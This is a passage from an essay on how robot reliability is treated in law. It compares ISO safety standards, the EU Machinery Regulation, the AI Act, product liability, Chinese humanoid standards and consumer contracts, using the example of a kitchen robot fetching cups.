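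IEEE (2025), an engineering association that sets standards, concluded that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without actively balancing. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

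Makers of balancing industrial robots do not yet have a dedicated ISO safety standard to follow. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage when national bodies comment on the text. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told a conference in Seoul that the group was aiming to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's report on her talk, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026).

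Even the finished standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For homes, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch things, and a revision widens it to service robots in general. The 2014 edition already requires that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk of harm. Under that rule, a robot may bring the wrong cup of cold water, but its maker has to consider the chance that the wrong cup holds scalding tea.

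### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Manufacturers can usually choose whether to follow a standard, although customers and regulators may insist on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets mandatory health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers have to assess the risks of both the "intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse".

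Foreseeable misuse matters when a proof assumes that people will behave in a certain way, such as a proof that the robot never drops a cup if the person keeps hold of it. If it is foreseeable that people will let go early, the manufacturer has to deal with the resulting risk, even if the proof is logically valid.

One requirement in the regulation is close to the view of Kwok and colleagues. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour that act with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do and why. A maker could partly meet this requirement through legible motion or spoken questions, but the regulation does not set a minimum score.

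The EU Machinery Regulation's definition of machinery doesn't fit general-purpose robots very well. It covers parts joined "for a specific application", including assemblies that lack only the software for an application the manufacturer foresees. A robot that accepts almost any spoken request has no obvious single application, so its maker has to describe what it is for, in something like a bounded claim, before anyone can assess the risks.

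The definition of a *substantial modification* is less demanding than the bounded view. It covers physical or digital changes only if the manufacturer did not plan them and they both create or increase a risk and make new protective measures necessary. Planned monthly updates would not count. The manufacturer remains responsible for their safety, but the definition does not require it to repeat every test after each update. The bounded view would require this whenever an update could affect the results.

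The Machinery Regulation may not apply to the kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and it doesn't define "household appliance". A wifi-connected robot that fetches cups in a home could plausibly be one, though the same robot in a factory would be machinery.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act also requires the provider to define a system's "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use, through its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company that advertises a robot as able to tidy any kitchen can't easily claim later that it meant only one table under certain lighting. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, declare how accurate the systems are and keep monitoring them after sale. Of the rules discussed here, these come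 closest to requiring a reliability claim that has stated limits and stays true over the system's life.

These duties will apply to robots later than legislators first planned, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Robots can fall into either category.

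Machinery is no longer in that second group. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must instead add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a further legal act by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, stresses that legislators wanted to reorganise the duties, not remove them. The extent of a factory robot maker's monitoring and reporting duties therefore depends on an act the Commission has not yet adopted. If a home robot counts as radio equipment instead, the AI Act's rules may apply to it directly.

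### The safety people are entitled to expect

Safety rules apply before a robot reaches its user, while product liability law applies after someone has suffered harm and uses a different test. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive covers software as well as physical products, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

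Under the directive's introductory text, courts should consider what "the public at large" is entitled to expect. This resembles reliability as fit with expectations, except that the individual user's expectations don't set the standard. Courts also take into account how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A robot sold for people recovering from strokes might therefore have to be safer than one sold to healthy adults, even if a particular patient expected very little of it.

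The word "entitled" also deals with some of the problems that trust experiments revealed, because the standard doesn't depend only on what users actually expect. People who trusted a faulty robot in an emergency were not necessarily entitled to expect it to be right. A user who has grown used to a robot's dangerous behaviour does not lose her claim just because she no longer expects anything better. A maker can raise the standard its robot must meet by advertising it as able to look after someone's medicine.

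Under the directive, if a robot violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the maker has to rebut the presumption. Compliance helps the maker but doesn't guarantee a win, because a robot can meet every written requirement and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

It also extends the maker's responsibility over time. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that still controls the software can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of one needed for safety. Liability law therefore gives the maker a financial reason to keep an assurance case current, though it doesn't require one.

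### Task success in China's standards

European safety and liability rules rarely set a success rate for ordinary tasks, but China has begun to do so. According to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), a committee under China's industry ministry released a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI in February 2026. The framework covers topics from basic terms and components to safety and ethics. The first six national standards for humanoids followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027.

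Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) introduces them with a robot that picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to someone in a chair. The robot should successfully grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time and fragile or deformable ones at least 85% of the time. It should extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy, and the suggested top speed near people is 0.5 m/s. E Lei, whose organisation led drafting of the part on motion, calls these figures minimum standards.

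It is a low floor for a household. If a robot only just met both percentages for rigid cups, and the two kinds of error were independent, it would succeed at about

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

of requests, or roughly six out of seven. It would get through a day of 20 requests without a failure only about 4% of the time. The grasping test also shows only whether the robot can pick up a cup, not whether it picks up the one the person meant.

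The standards on motion and task performance are voluntary (JRJ, *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施*, 2026). In December 2026, the ministry sought comments on plans for nine mandatory standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that they include standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep identifying itself as a robot, obtain confirmation before intimate physical contact and not encourage emotional dependence. If it is adopted, some expectations about social behaviour will become mandatory in China. The proposals reported so far do not set a minimum success rate for bringing people what they asked for.

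### What is left to contract

Buyers and sellers settle most questions of usefulness between themselves, and their targets can be very specific. The Beijing Municipal Government's template for humanoid deployment plans, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, includes a sample entry for a robot that plugs connectors into battery packs at one factory. The robot has to recognise parts with at least 98% accuracy, plug them in successfully at least 99% of the time and take no more than 15 seconds each time. The entry specifies a place, a task and a required performance, much like the main claim of an assurance case.

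A household can't negotiate such terms. Consumer law supplies some of them. The EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods requires a product to match the contract and have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect of similar goods. A robot that often brings the wrong cup could fail this test, and the buyer could demand a repair or replacement. But it is hard to say what consumers can reasonably expect of a kind of product that few have owned.

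The rules can reach different verdicts on the same robot:

| What the kitchen robot does | Functional safety | Product liability | Consumer sales law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its speed monitor breaks, but nobody is hurt | Dangerous failure | No claim without damage | Buyer can probably demand a repair |
| It brings the wrong cup of cold water | No failure | No claim without damage | Depends on how often it happens |
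| It brings the wrong cup, and hot tea scalds her | No failure if the safety functions worked | Claim if the robot was less safe than people may expect | Depends on what a buyer can reasonably expect |
| It keeps declining requests because of glare | No failure | No claim without damage | Depends on how often it happens |

Institutions thus set fixed requirements to prevent injury, judge defects by an expectation test, and mostly leave usefulness to contracts. This is only weak evidence about what "reliable" ought to mean, since legislators wrote the rules to prevent and compensate harm, not to define the word. But it shows that people can apply more than one test to the same robot without contradiction, as long as they state what each test is meant to determine.

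The division is least clear when a misunderstanding causes an injury. If a patient asks for "my pills" and the robot hands him someone else's, every safety function may have worked correctly. A court would then have to decide how well the public is entitled to expect a robot to understand an ambiguous request. Earlier judgments offer little guidance because the new directive is so recent.
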